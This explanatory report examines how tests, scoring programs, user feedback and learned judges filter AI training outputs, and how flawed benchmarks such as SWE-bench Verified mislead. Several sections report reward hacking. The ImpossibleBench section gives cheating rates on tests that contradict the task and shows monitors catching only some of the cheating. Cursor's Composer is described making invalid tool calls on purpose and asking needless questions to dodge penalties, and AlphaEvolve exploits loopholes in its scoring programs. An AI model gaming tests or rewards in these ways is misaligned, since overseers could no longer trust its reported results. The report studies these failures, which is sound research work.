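The mix of reasons changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more patches that passed without solving the problem. Claude Opus 4 had only slightly more patches accepted than 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its patches that would once have failed the tests now fell short only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Claude models.

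Training on tests may explain this pattern, since a test-filtered loop gives no reward for tidy code, but METR's results can't show the cause because METR did not study how the companies trained these models. Cursor's account of Composer 2.5 offers some indirect support for this explanation. The company used a separate method to improve coding style and communication, which it says existing benchmarks capture poorly. When the model does something undesirable, Cursor inserts a short hint at that point in the record, looks at how the hint changes the model's probabilities, and trains the model to behave that way without the hint.

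In METR's study, the models had one attempt at each issue and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise their patches after a review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems, so it does not claim that the models were unable to write acceptable patches. The study covers part of one benchmark with one setup, and the reviewers may have recognized some of the human patches. Maintainers' standards may also shift as AI writes more of the code they review. The gap seemed to widen over time, but METR calls this evidence weak, and the widening was no longer statistically significant among the leading models alone. The newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025. Nobody seems to have repeated the study with models from 2026, which may do better.

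### Tests that reject correct work

METR's main analysis assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. In a side check of 31 failed patches, covering 27 issues, METR found only one issue where valid work had failed the tests. But METR did not choose those patches at random, and a much larger audit of the same benchmark found that this problem was common among the hardest issues.

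OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 problems from an older benchmark and keep 500 they judged good. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems, which its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found material flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them. That is about 82 problems, so at least 16% of the benchmark is flawed.

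In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution did not need. For example, pyreverse is a tool that draws diagrams of a program's structure, and one issue asked for those diagrams to include the types that programmers had written in their code. The programmer who fixed the issue created a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests load that function by name. The name does not appear in the issue, so a correct patch that uses a different name fails before the tests can check what the patch does.

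Another 18.8% of the audited problems had tests for behaviour that the description left out. In one case, a pull request had fixed three issues in a mathematics library. The benchmark describes only one of them to the model but runs the tests for all three, and models often fixed that one correctly but still failed.

Tests like these are hard to pass by programming skill alone, but a model can pass them if it remembers what the original programmer did. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not ask for. In its written reasoning, the model mentioned that a parameter with this name had probably appeared in a later version of the software. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks.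 A test that depends on its author's arbitrary choices therefore rewards knowledge of those choices, much as the similarity score in SWE-RL did. OpenAI has stopped reporting results on the benchmark, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated screen flagged 286 tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 broken, and engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken. Besides the faults OpenAI had found in the earlier benchmark, the reviewers found misleading task descriptions and tests that checked too little to catch incomplete fixes.

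OpenAI explains that the programmers who wrote these tests wanted to confirm that one particular change worked, often one they had discussed at length with the maintainers, and had no reason to make the tests fair to every possible solution. A test for `get_annotation` is sensible in a project that has a function with that name.

Training tasks come from the same kind of source as benchmark tasks, so they are likely to have the same faults. A flawed test in a benchmark produces a misleading score, but in a training loop it changes what the model learns. The loop discards good patches and rewards lucky guesses about names when a test is too strict, and it rewards unfinished work when a test is too loose.

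Reflection AI tried to remove such tasks with AI judges before training Beam. One judge looks for unfair tests and, where practical, writes an alternative solution that fits the description to see whether the tests reject it. Another looks for weak tests. Before seeing the tests, it lists the requirements it finds in the description and the code. It then checks whether the tests cover each requirement and tries to pass them with an incomplete solution. The team discarded tasks that failed these checks, as well as tasks that an existing model solved reliably.

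AI judges probably miss some faults, especially gaps in the tests. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, engineers flagged thin test coverage in 9.4% of the tasks, while OpenAI's agents flagged it in 4.1%. Noticing a missing test requires an idea of what people would want from the feature, which the code and existing tests may not reveal.

### How often models game the tests

A model can also pass the tests without doing the task, which is a form of reward hacking. This is hard to measure on ordinary tasks because a patch that games the tests and one that does the task both pass.

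In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests in two existing benchmarks to contradict the written task, so that no model could pass honestly. For example, if the task implies that the answer for some input is 2, a changed test might expect 3. They told the models to follow the written task and leave the tests alone. Any model that passes must have broken these instructions, so the pass rate measures how often it cheats.

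On the version based on SWE-bench, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks when one expected value was wrong, and on 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained programming problems with one wrong expected value, it cheated on only 2.9%. All the models date from 2025. The more capable ones generally cheated more on the SWE-bench tasks, although newer Claude models cheated less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

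The rates also depended heavily on the conditions.

| Change in conditions | Cheating rate before | Cheating rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions (GPT-5, short problems) | 92% | 1% |
| Option to stop and ask for a person (GPT-5, SWE-bench tasks) | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and ask for a person (o3, SWE-bench tasks) | 49% | 12% |
| Several attempts with feedback instead of one (average of all models, SWE-bench tasks) | 33% | 38% |

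Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero, but the models did worse on the original, solvable tasks, where seeing the tests also helps with honest work. Letting the models read the tests but not change them preserved their performance on those tasks and stopped some of the cheating.

These figures come from tasks that models have no honest way to pass, so they don't estimate how often models cheat on normal tasks. But training sets can contain impossible tasks by accident. If the tests require a function name that appears nowhere in the description, an honest model can pass only by luck or memory. Training on such tasks rewards guessing, recall and cheating, which is a good reason to remove them first.

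A newer benchmark, *OWE-Bench* (2026), found far less cheating on 26 long engineering tasks. After a review of all 2,912 attempts by 14 models, only eight scores (0.3%) were set to zero because the model had exploited something it should not have used, and no model's rank changed. The tasks could be solved honestly, and a separate verifier without internet access held the hidden inputs and correct answers. The paper warns that finding no attempts to cheat doesn't prove that there were none.

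Less is known about cheating during training. Cursor reports that as Composer 2.5 improved, it found increasingly sophisticated ways around its tasks. In some feature-deletion tasks, it recovered information about the missing code from files left in the project. Cursor caught these cases with AI monitoring tools, but gives only examples and no overall rate. Reflection AI removed leftover traces of the solution from Beam's environments and had an AI judge examine every patch that passed. Patches the judge considered successful hacks received zero reward.

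Zhong and colleagues tested AI monitors of this kind on cheating attempts. The monitors detected 86–89% of attempts on the short problems but only 42–65% on the SWE-bench tasks, which involve several files. Some of the patches rewarded in a large coding loop therefore probably cheated, and training on them makes cheating more likely, perhaps outside coding as well.

### When the filter is a scoring program

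Tests usually pass or fail an output, but some systems use a program that gives each output a score. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses a language model to write variations on existing programs, scores the results and puts the best ones in the model's prompts as the starting point for the next variations. The loop doesn't retrain the model. The user typically supplies the scoring program.

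In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known results in most cases and improved on them in several. They found that the choice of scoring program strongly affected the results.

Sometimes the system found loopholes, which Georgiev and colleagues call the "cheating phenomenon". One cause was that the scoring program checked a condition only at certain points when it should hold everywhere. Suppose a problem asks for a function that is never negative, and the program checks its value at 1,000 points. The search may find a function that dips below zero between two of those points, which scores highly but doesn't solve the problem. Another cause was scoring that relied on a cheap, unreliable language model. The search could also drift towards trivial solutions that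 met the conditions but were uninteresting, and the team had to design scoring programs that avoided them.

An accurate scoring program can also be a poor guide. In one problem, the goal was to arrange cylinders so that each touches all the others. The obvious score is the number of cylinders that touch, but this doesn't show whether an arrangement is nearly right. A score based on the distances between the cylinders worked better and faster.

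Another team of mathematicians met the same difficulties on a problem in geometry. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) describes a search for a function whose value falls as a certain procedure runs, which could help to show that the procedure always ends. In the first few runs, some functions "cheated" by using information that simply tracked how far the procedure had gone, such as the number of certain objects created so far. Such a function can change in the right direction without explaining why the procedure must end. The team changed the setup and used AlphaEvolve's visual displays to spot perfect scores that came from a weak test suite or a fault in the scoring.

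People who use AlphaEvolve seem to learn what their scoring program lacks mainly by watching it fail. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people worked with the system, found that reward hacking was a frequent problem. One user said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating." AlphaEvolve's developers had built in an AI critic that looks for common loopholes before a run starts, and it caught many of them. To find the rest, users typically started a trial run, watched what the search produced, corrected the objective and started again. They had wanted the requirements they added this way from the start, but had not thought to write them down until a program got a high score without meeting them.

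## How does the loop run when people decide?

In the loops described so far, people judged in advance by writing tests, formal statements and scoring programs. With a human filter, people judge the outputs directly. A company can base the reward on what customers do with an output, or it can show a customer several outputs and train on the one the customer picks. It can also train a judge model on people's comparisons and use it for the rest of the filtering.

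### Cursor Tab: accepting a suggestion

Cursor's code editor has an autocomplete feature called Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit. The model runs whenever the programmer types a character or moves the cursor. If it is confident enough, the editor shows its prediction as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how Cursor trains the model on whether programmers accept its suggestions. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor itself reported that figure and all the results below for Tab and for Composer's training on users.

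Cursor wanted to show fewer unwanted suggestions, because they distract people. Often a programmer's next step can't be predicted from the code, and it is best to show nothing. One solution is a separate filter at the moment of use. In 2022 a researcher, Parth Thakkar, found one in GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant. It was a small statistical model with 11 inputs, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot showed nothing when the score was below 15%. Cursor instead changed the generator so that it would stop producing suggestions people were unlikely to accept.

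Jain gives a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so a model that maximizes the reward shows a suggestion above that point and nothing below it. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on whether the model jumps to another place in the code.

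Programmers accept or reject each suggestion, but Cursor's researchers set how much each decision counts. With these numbers, one acceptance offsets three rejections. Changing the numbers would make the model interrupt users more or less often, even if users behaved as before.

The rewards take the place of the weight Z in Davis and Recht's update. That update requires outputs from the current model, so after each training step Cursor releases the new version to users and collects their reactions. The cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Jain contrasts this with most other companies, which train on fixed datasets or paid raters' labels and release a new model every few months.

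The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes over the same number of requests, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, because 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. Suppose the old model showed 100 suggestions and users accepted 30. The new model would show 79 and users would still accept about 30, but they would reject about 49 instead of 70. Almost all of the gain would therefore have come from withholding suggestions that people would have rejected.

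### Composer: what users do after an edit

Composer, Cursor's larger coding model, edits whole projects on request. It learns mostly from simulated tasks like those described in the previous section. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the user is the hardest part of the real situation to simulate, much harder than the computer on which the model's commands run. Researchers have built models that imitate users, but these introduce errors, so Cursor began training on real users as well.

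Each cycle has five steps and takes about five hours:

1. The editor records what users do in response to the current version of Composer.
2. Cursor turns these records, which run to billions of tokens, into rewards.
3. The training system adjusts the model's parameters accordingly.
4. Cursor runs the new version on its test suites to check that it has not become worse.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and the cycle starts again.

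The tests in the fourth step include CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' coding sessions, according to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). A version that does badly on tasks that Cursor's engineers consider typical therefore never reaches users, even if they would have liked it.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different groups of users. With the updated model, edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses came 10.3% faster. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. Whether an edit stays in the codebase reflects a later judgment than Tab's measure does, because an edit can survive only if the programmer still wants it after seeing what it does.

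Composer also learned to avoid bad scores by making invalid tool calls on purpose. Tool calls are its requests to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to make one when it was likely to fail at a task, and the failure never counted against it. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

The other way involved clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and code it didn't write couldn't lower its score, so Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a question. Cursor wants such questions when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward limited them, and without a fix the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. The team noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

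Both cases have the same arithmetic as Tab's reward. An attempt that will probably fail has a negative expected reward, so any option worth zero is better. Tab's designers wanted the model to take the zero-reward option when it was unsure, but Composer's designers created one by accident, first by discarding examples and then by scoring only the code the model wrote.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with when real people use the model, because a user who wants something done will notice cheating, while in simulation a cheating model just scores higher. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. That condition is the weak point, because users may not complain when the model asks an unnecessary question instead of making a bad edit, and they can approve of flattery or of mistakes they have missed.

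Most interactions are short, and Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Cursor expects feedback on longer tasks to come less often, but to cover a finished piece of work rather than a single edit.

### Which users, and how their replies become rewards

The loop can learn only from users whose data Cursor collects. Cursor promises not to train on the code of anyone who has Privacy Mode on. The setting is on by default for Enterprise teams, and administrators can prevent members from turning it off, so programmers at large companies are probably underrepresented in the training data. In a post on the company's forum, *Grok-Code-Fast-1 Data Retention/Training Policy (Free Period)*, a user quotes Cursor's security page as stating that more than half of all users have the setting on. That figure is second-hand and may be out of date.

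The data may also influence models outside the editor. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* describes a model for general knowledge work, built with SpaceXAI and trained partly on trillions of tokens of users' interactions with code and software tools. SpaceX has since bought Cursor, which announced the purchase in August (Cursor, 2026). Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that SpaceX renamed the editor Grok Build.

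A keypress is easy to record, but a dissatisfied message needs interpretation. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team describes collecting 125,528 sessions in which senior software engineers at the company used a coding assistant. An AI model, Qwen-Plus, then labelled each of the engineers' replies positive, neutral or negative. "No, revert it" is an obvious rejection. Rephrasing the same request is a less obvious one, since it suggests that the assistant misunderstood the first time.

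The instructions required Qwen-Plus to quote the words that supported each label and to choose neutral when in doubt. It had to record separately whether the criticism was fair, because people sometimes reject work that did exactly what they asked for.

Excluding the opening requests, 76.6% of replies were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. People tend to go on to the next request when the work is good and to comment when it isn't. Qwen-Plus was highly confident in 81.8% of its negative labels but only 18.7% of its neutral ones, so many of the neutral replies may reflect unstated approval or mild disappointment. One of the team's three training methods teaches the model to prefer approved work to rejected work. It doesn't use the neutral replies, so the model learns mainly from complaints.

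Training on this data improved the model on five internal benchmarks, by 13.3 percentage points on one of them. The Qwen Team describes its approach as treating the user directly as the verifier, but Qwen-Plus interprets the engineers' replies before they are used in training. If it mistakes sarcasm for praise, the loop rewards work that the engineer disliked. Still, interpreting an actual reply is easier than predicting how a person would react to an output nobody has seen.

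### Picking one of several outputs

A Tab user sees one suggestion and can accept or reject it. Some image generators show four pictures for each prompt and let the user choose one to enlarge or develop further. That user compares outputs for the same request, like the programmer choosing among the five working sorting functions.

A company that wants to train on these choices stores the prompt, the chosen picture and the other three. It can fine-tune the generator on the chosen pictures alone, which is rejection sampling with a person as the filter. Or it can train on three comparisons per choice, each pairing the chosen picture with one the user passed over. The second method uses more information because it includes the rejected pictures.

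Picking changes the generator even when no picture is wrong. Suppose 10% of the portraits it produces have warm evening light, and every user prefers them. If users pick one picture from each set of four, the chance that at least one has warm light is 1 − 0.9⁴, so one round of picking raises the share from 10% to about 34% of the chosen pictures. If users don't care about the lighting, the share stays at 10%. Repeated rounds of picking popular features can narrow a model's range.

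The person who picks a picture usually wrote the prompt, whereas paid raters have to guess what someone else wanted. But frequent users contribute more choices than occasional ones, and most people choose before they have used the picture for anything. Users can also choose only from what the generator offered. If all four pictures are poor, the user may pick the least bad one, which then enters the kept set with nothing to distinguish it from a picture the user liked.

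Companies can also collect reactions to single outputs and train a model to predict them. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained on "Love Reactions", which chat users can give to replies they like. Across ten past updates to the chat model, the predicted and actual rates of these reactions had a correlation of 0.95. With only ten updates, the true correlation could be as low as about 0.8, which would still be strong.

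This result shows that the reward model can predict how often people will react with "Love", but it is weaker evidence about what they want from a reply. The paper reports a positive correlation with long-term use of the product but advises against relying on the reward model alone, because the model mostly captures positive tone. It recommends separate checks for helpfulness, factual accuracy, instruction following and safety.

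### Training a judge on comparisons

Asking people about every output is too slow for a loop that produces millions of them, so engineers often use a learned judge instead. To train one, they typically show raters two replies to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then train a model to give each reply a score r, so that the formula

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

matches the raters' choices as closely as possible. A reply that scores 1 point more than another should win 73% of the comparisons between them, and a lead of 2 points means 88%. Only the differences matter. Adding 10 to every score would change nothing, so a high score means "better than the alternatives" rather than "good enough".

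The trained judge's scores can be used for the rejection sampling described earlier, by keeping the highest-scoring of N replies to each prompt (best-of-N selection). They can also serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, often after subtracting the average score of the other replies to the same prompt.

Unlike a pass-or-fail filter, best-of-N favours the replies the judge ranks highest. If u is the share of the generator's replies that score below a given reply, and there are no ties, that reply is N·uᴺ⁻¹ times as common in the kept set as in the generator's output. With N = 4, a reply at the top becomes four times as common, one in the middle becomes half as common, and one that beats only a quarter of the others becomes one-sixteenth as common. Raising N makes the selection stricter, so the kept set depends more on the judge's preferences.

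This selection can lose disagreement among raters that the judge's scores capture. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a short answer to some question and 40% prefer a detailed one. The judge can represent this correctly by scoring the short answer about 0.4 higher. But best-of-N keeps only the highest-scoring answer, so when both are candidates it never keeps the detailed one, even though 40% of raters prefer it.

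The judge reflects the judgement of the raters and of whoever wrote their instructions, and it stops changing when the team stops collecting comparisons. The generator keeps changing, so the judge increasingly scores outputs unlike those the raters saw. The Qwen Team makes this point in *The Verification Horizon*, calling a reward model trained on users' reactions a "static, lossy proxy" for what they want. The team expects a stronger generator to exploit the gap between that proxy and what users want.

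The team compares filters by how cheaply they work at scale, how much of the user's intent they reflect, and how well they resist exploitation. In its view, tests are cheap at scale and resist exploitation well, AI judges are cheap at scale and reflect intent well, and expert review reflects intent and resists exploitation well. The team does not know of a filter that does well on all three.

### Judges with written rubrics

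A rubric is a written list of criteria that teams use to make a judge's scores more consistent. The Qwen Team used rubrics for web pages, which are hard to evaluate with tests because code that runs without errors can still produce an ugly or confusing page. The judge received a page's source code and screenshots and scored the page against a checklist that averaged 25.9 items. About 38% of the items concerned whether the page worked, 13% its visual quality and 13% its layout. Most of the rest dealt with content and ease of use.

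The team compared the judge with human evaluations of eight models on 671 tasks. The better of two judge models, Qwen3.6-Max, ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did. Its rank correlation implies that it agreed with people on which model was better in 25 of the 28 pairs. But it agreed with them on only 34–36% of 15,698 individual match-ups. If ties were possible, random guessing would agree about as often.

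Both results can be true because errors on individual pages tend to cancel out over hundreds of tasks. Ranking models requires only the average to be right, while a training loop acts on each page separately. The lower figure therefore matters more for a filter, although a loop can still learn from noisy scores if the errors are random. The judge's different versions also agreed closely with each other, but that doesn't show that their scores are accurate.

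Some of the errors were systematic. When the team trained a model with judges that looked at code and screenshots, the model learned to raise its scores by writing longer and longer code. The team then built a judge that scores the code together with recordings of the page in use. To make the recordings, an AI model plans a series of actions, such as clicking a button or filling in a form, and a program carries them out in a real browser. With this judge, code length stayed stable and test scores rose further.

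The team also tried using this judge to select the best of every four pages. After a partly trained model learned from the selected pages, its score in the team's human evaluation rose from 78 to 84. This is better evidence than a higher score from the judge, because people assessed the final pages.

The team found that human evaluators agreed with each other more often when they used a rubric, partly because they became less likely to prefer impressive pages that didn't work. A rubric can thus correct a hasty preference, but it also moves the decision from the evaluators to whoever wrote it. For the judge that used the browser, an automated step wrote the checklist for each page, so people influenced those criteria mainly through the user's request and the instructions Qwen's researchers gave the system.

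### Mixing correctness with style

Cursor combined several kinds of judgement in the reward for Composer 2, the successor to Composer 1.5. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* lists rewards for correctness, succinctness, conformity to software engineering principles, coding style and communication. It also lists penalties for poor use of tools, such as creating a to-do list and leaving items unfinished. Researchers observed the model during training and occasionally added rewards to correct habits they noticed, such as writing long chains of reasoning in code comments.

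Combining these signals in one number can give a minor signal too much weight. GRPO compares several attempts at the same task by subtracting the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of the rewards' spread. Suppose eight attempts all pass the tests and earn 1 point, and four of them earn an extra 0.01 for style. The standard deviation is 0.005, so the four with the style bonus get a weight of +1 and the others −1. These weights are about as large as those in a group where some attempts pass and others fail. Cursor left out the division for this reason.

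Another part of the reward penalizes effort. The penalty for an amount of effort x is

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

where k and q are settings that Cursor chose, and x combines the length of the model's reasoning and messages with the number of tool calls and turns. The penalty rises quickly at first and then more slowly. For instance, with k = 1 and q = 0.5, the first three units of effort cost 2 points in total, but three more units after the first 99 cost only about 0.3. The model therefore learns to finish easy tasks quickly while still working for a long time on hard ones.

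This formula is based on the assumption that a delay annoys users more on a small request than on a large one. That seems reasonable, but Cursor's researchers built it into the reward, so no user could contradict it during this stage of training. In training on live users, as with Composer 1.5, a user could object by undoing an edit or sending a complaint.

### DeepSeekMath-V2: experts train the judge, then leave the loop

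Mathematical proofs in ordinary language are another case where no program can check the output. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek trained a language model to judge such proofs, then used it to train a proof generator. They call the judge a verifier, but this report counts it as a learned judge because it imitates experts' scores.

The team collected 17,503 problems from a website for mathematics competitions and had an existing DeepSeek model write proofs. Mathematical experts then scored a random sample of the proofs against a rubric. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound one with minor errors or missing details got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0. The team used reinforcement learning to train the judge to write a review and predict the expert's score. The judge's reward was 1 minus the difference between the two scores, so it earned 0.5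 if it predicted 0.5 for a proof the expert had scored 1.

The judge could still earn the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right low score for a made-up reason. The experts therefore also scored the judge's reviews, checking whether the faults they cited existed and justified the score. The team trained a second model on the experts' scores to assess reviews automatically, and multiplied the judge's reward by that model's assessment. The average quality of the judge's reviews rose from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by the second model rather than the experts.

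The generator then trained on the judge's scores. It had to write a proof followed by a review of its own work, and the reward gave the proof a weight of 0.76 and the review 0.24. Assuming full marks for any review that is honest, the possible rewards look like this:

| Judge's score for the proof | Generator's score for its own proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
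| 0.5 | 1 | at most 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The generator therefore does better by admitting a fault than by hiding it, and best by fixing it first. The rubric also requires a proof to show its steps clearly. AlphaProof's reward includes nothing like this, but the judge's score, unlike Lean, can't guarantee correctness.

As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and the judge needed new training examples. At first the team showed experts several of the judge's reviews of each proof to speed up their work. It then automated the process. The judge reviews each proof many times, and further automated assessments check every fault it reports. If enough of the harshest reviews are confirmed, the proof gets their score. If no review finds a real fault, the proof gets a score of 1. In unclear cases the team discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

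In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced the experts completely. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgement but give no figure. If the judge consistently misses some kind of error, a proof containing it would pass every review and get a label of 1, and training on that label would teach the judge to rate such proofs as sound. A mathematician might also miss the error, but not because of a blind spot shared with the model learning from the labels.

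Experts also graded the final evaluation, finding that the system had solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO and giving it 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human contestant scored 90. The system used a large computing budget, writing many proofs of each problem and revising them for up to 16 rounds. The results suggest that the judge learned something from the experts' early scores that carried over to harder problems. The experts still assessed only whether a proof was complete and correct, which mathematicians largely agree on.

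## How much about people can one accept-or-reject decision carry?

The training process receives the same kind of label, accept or reject, when a programmer presses Tab and when Lean's kernel checks a proof. Information theory sets an upper limit on how much any label can add to what a model could know about people's purposes, and that limit is zero for a label from a proof checker.

### Entropy and mutual information

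Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. A choice among four equally likely options has two bits, because two yes-or-no questions settle it. Entropy is lower when some outcomes are more likely than others, since a guess is then right more often.

Suppose a programmer accepts 30% of the suggestions she sees. An outcome with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, which is 1.74 bits for an acceptance and 0.51 for a rejection. Entropy is the average surprise, so each of her decisions has an entropy of 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.7 × 0.51 = 0.88 bits.

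Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If H(X) is the entropy of X, and H(X|Y) is the entropy that remains on average after someone learns Y, then

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

The mutual information between X and Y is zero when they are independent, and it can't exceed the entropy of either one. It is symmetric, so H(X) − H(X|Y) equals H(Y) − H(Y|X).

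### Task, generator and decision

Let G be the person's purposes, S the task as the model sees it, C the candidate the generator writes, and A the decision to accept or reject it. One attempt leaves a record of S, C and A. Learning these one at a time splits the record's information about G into three parts:

I(S,C,A;G) = H(G) − H(G|S,C,A)

= [H(G) − H(G|S)] + [H(G|S) − H(G|S,C)] + [H(G|S,C) − H(G|S,C,A)]

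= I(S;G) + I(C;G|S) + I(A;G|S,C)

The middle line only adds and subtracts the same two quantities. The result is the chain rule for mutual information, which holds for any four quantities, so the split needs no assumptions about people or models.

| Channel | Term | Information about the person's purposes in... |
|---|---|---|
| Task channel | I(S;G) | the task as the model sees it |
| Generator channel | I(C;G\|S) | the candidate, beyond what the task already gives |
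| Decision channel | I(A;G\|S,C) | the decision, beyond what the task and candidate already give |

In the example of the shop's discount software, suppose only two things about the owner's purposes are uncertain: whether a customer's two vouchers add up or only the larger counts, and whether discounts round up or down. If all four combinations are equally likely, G has two bits. The task description gives the rounding rule but leaves out customers with two vouchers, so the task channel carries one bit. The other bit has to come from the candidate or the decision.

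The task channel usually carries some information about people. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats a reward that a designer writes for a robot as evidence of what the designer wants, not as a definition of it. The paper extends this to things nobody meant as messages, such as an untrodden carpet in a busy room, which suggests that people want to keep off it. Similarly, a Lean statement that a mathematician typed is evidence that somebody thought the theorem worth proving.

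The generator channel carries something only if the generator has information about the purposes that is missing from the task description. A model trained on the code of many shops may have learned that most of them count only the larger voucher, and its candidate will then be more likely to do the same. Another model could learn this from the candidate, but the generator already had the information, so it learns nothing new about people by training on its own candidates. How much information about people models get from human text is a separate, empirical question.

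### A checker applied to a visible statement

A proof checker computes its verdict from the statement and the proof. Anyone who has both, along with Lean's definitions and the list of permitted axioms, can reproduce the verdict, so H(A|S,C) = 0. The decision channel can't exceed that entropy, so it is also zero. Random time-outs would make the verdict less predictable, but the channel would still be zero because they have nothing to do with anyone's purposes.

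The same holds for a test suite that the model can read. If the visible tests include a customer with two vouchers, the owner's rule is part of S. The task channel then carries both bits, and running the tests adds no information about the owner.

A verdict that adds no bits can still be very useful for training. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that a mathematical problem with a unique answer already determines that answer, so the answer's entropy is zero once the problem is known. Finding it may still take a great deal of computation. They distinguish this kind of information, which ignores how much computation is needed, from the information that a particular model can use. The same distinction applies to Lean's verdicts. Each one follows entirely from the statement and the proof, but it is useful to AlphaProof because its network can't reliably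 do the computation itself.

### Hidden tests

Hidden tests are different, because the model can't work out the verdict from what it sees. Call the tests T. The verdict now depends on S, C and T, and the person's purposes can affect it only by way of the tests. The data-processing inequality, another textbook result, states that processing a signal can't increase the information in it. It gives

I(A;G|S,C) ≤ I(T;G|S,C)

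The accept-or-reject decision can therefore add, at most, the information about the person's purposes that the test author put into the tests and that the task and the candidate don't already provide.

In the shop example, suppose the test author asked the owner about customers with two vouchers and wrote a test for her rule. The verdict on a candidate that adds the vouchers together then carries the full missing bit. If the author never thought of such customers, the verdict carries no information about the rule. The same is true if the author tossed a coin to choose the expected result, although the test would look the same to the model and would reject about half of all candidates.

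Repeated attempts leak information about the tests. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) analyses a search that keeps a new program only if it scores better than the current one on a fixed pool of test cases. Each comparison reveals one bit about the pool, and the bits add up over the rounds. *A New Approach to Adaptive Data Analysis and Learning via Maximal Leakage* (2019) describes the practical effect in data-science competitions. Organizers repeatedly return scores from the same hidden test set, and scores on a fresh set at the end show that the entries overfitted to the first.

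But these bits are about the tests, and only some of them are also about people. A thousand attempts at one coding task can reveal up to a thousand bits about its hidden tests, which may be enough to work out that they call a function named `get_annotation`. The user who reported the issue may not care about the function's name. The tests can't provide more information about the owner's rule than the test author had, however many attempts the loop makes.

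The inequality also covers learned judges. People's purposes affect their comparisons, the comparisons shape the judge, and the judge scores the outputs. If raters made 10,000 choices, each between two replies, those choices add at most 10,000 bits about what people want, even if the judge scores a billion outputs. The judge may contain more information about people from its earlier training on human text, but the scoring adds none. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) applies this reasoning to a proxy reward that an AI agent infers from its designer's choices. The designer must have supplied at least as many bits as the proxy contains about the true reward. The paper argues that safe behaviour would require an impractically large number of bits.

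### A person's decision

Nobody can compute a person's decision from the task and the candidate alone, so the decision can carry new information. The amount is at most the entropy of the decision.

| Decision | Most it can carry |
|---|---|
| Accept or reject, 50% accepted | 1 bit |
| Accept or reject, 30% accepted | 0.88 bits |
| Accept or reject, 10% accepted | 0.47 bits |
| Accept or reject, 1% accepted | 0.08 bits |
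| Pick one of four | 2 bits |

The programmer who picked one of five working sorting functions could convey at most log₂5, or about 2.3, bits. The functions' test results add no information about the programmer, because anyone could run the same tests. Mao and colleagues prove that a choice among N fixed candidates conveys at most log₂N bits.

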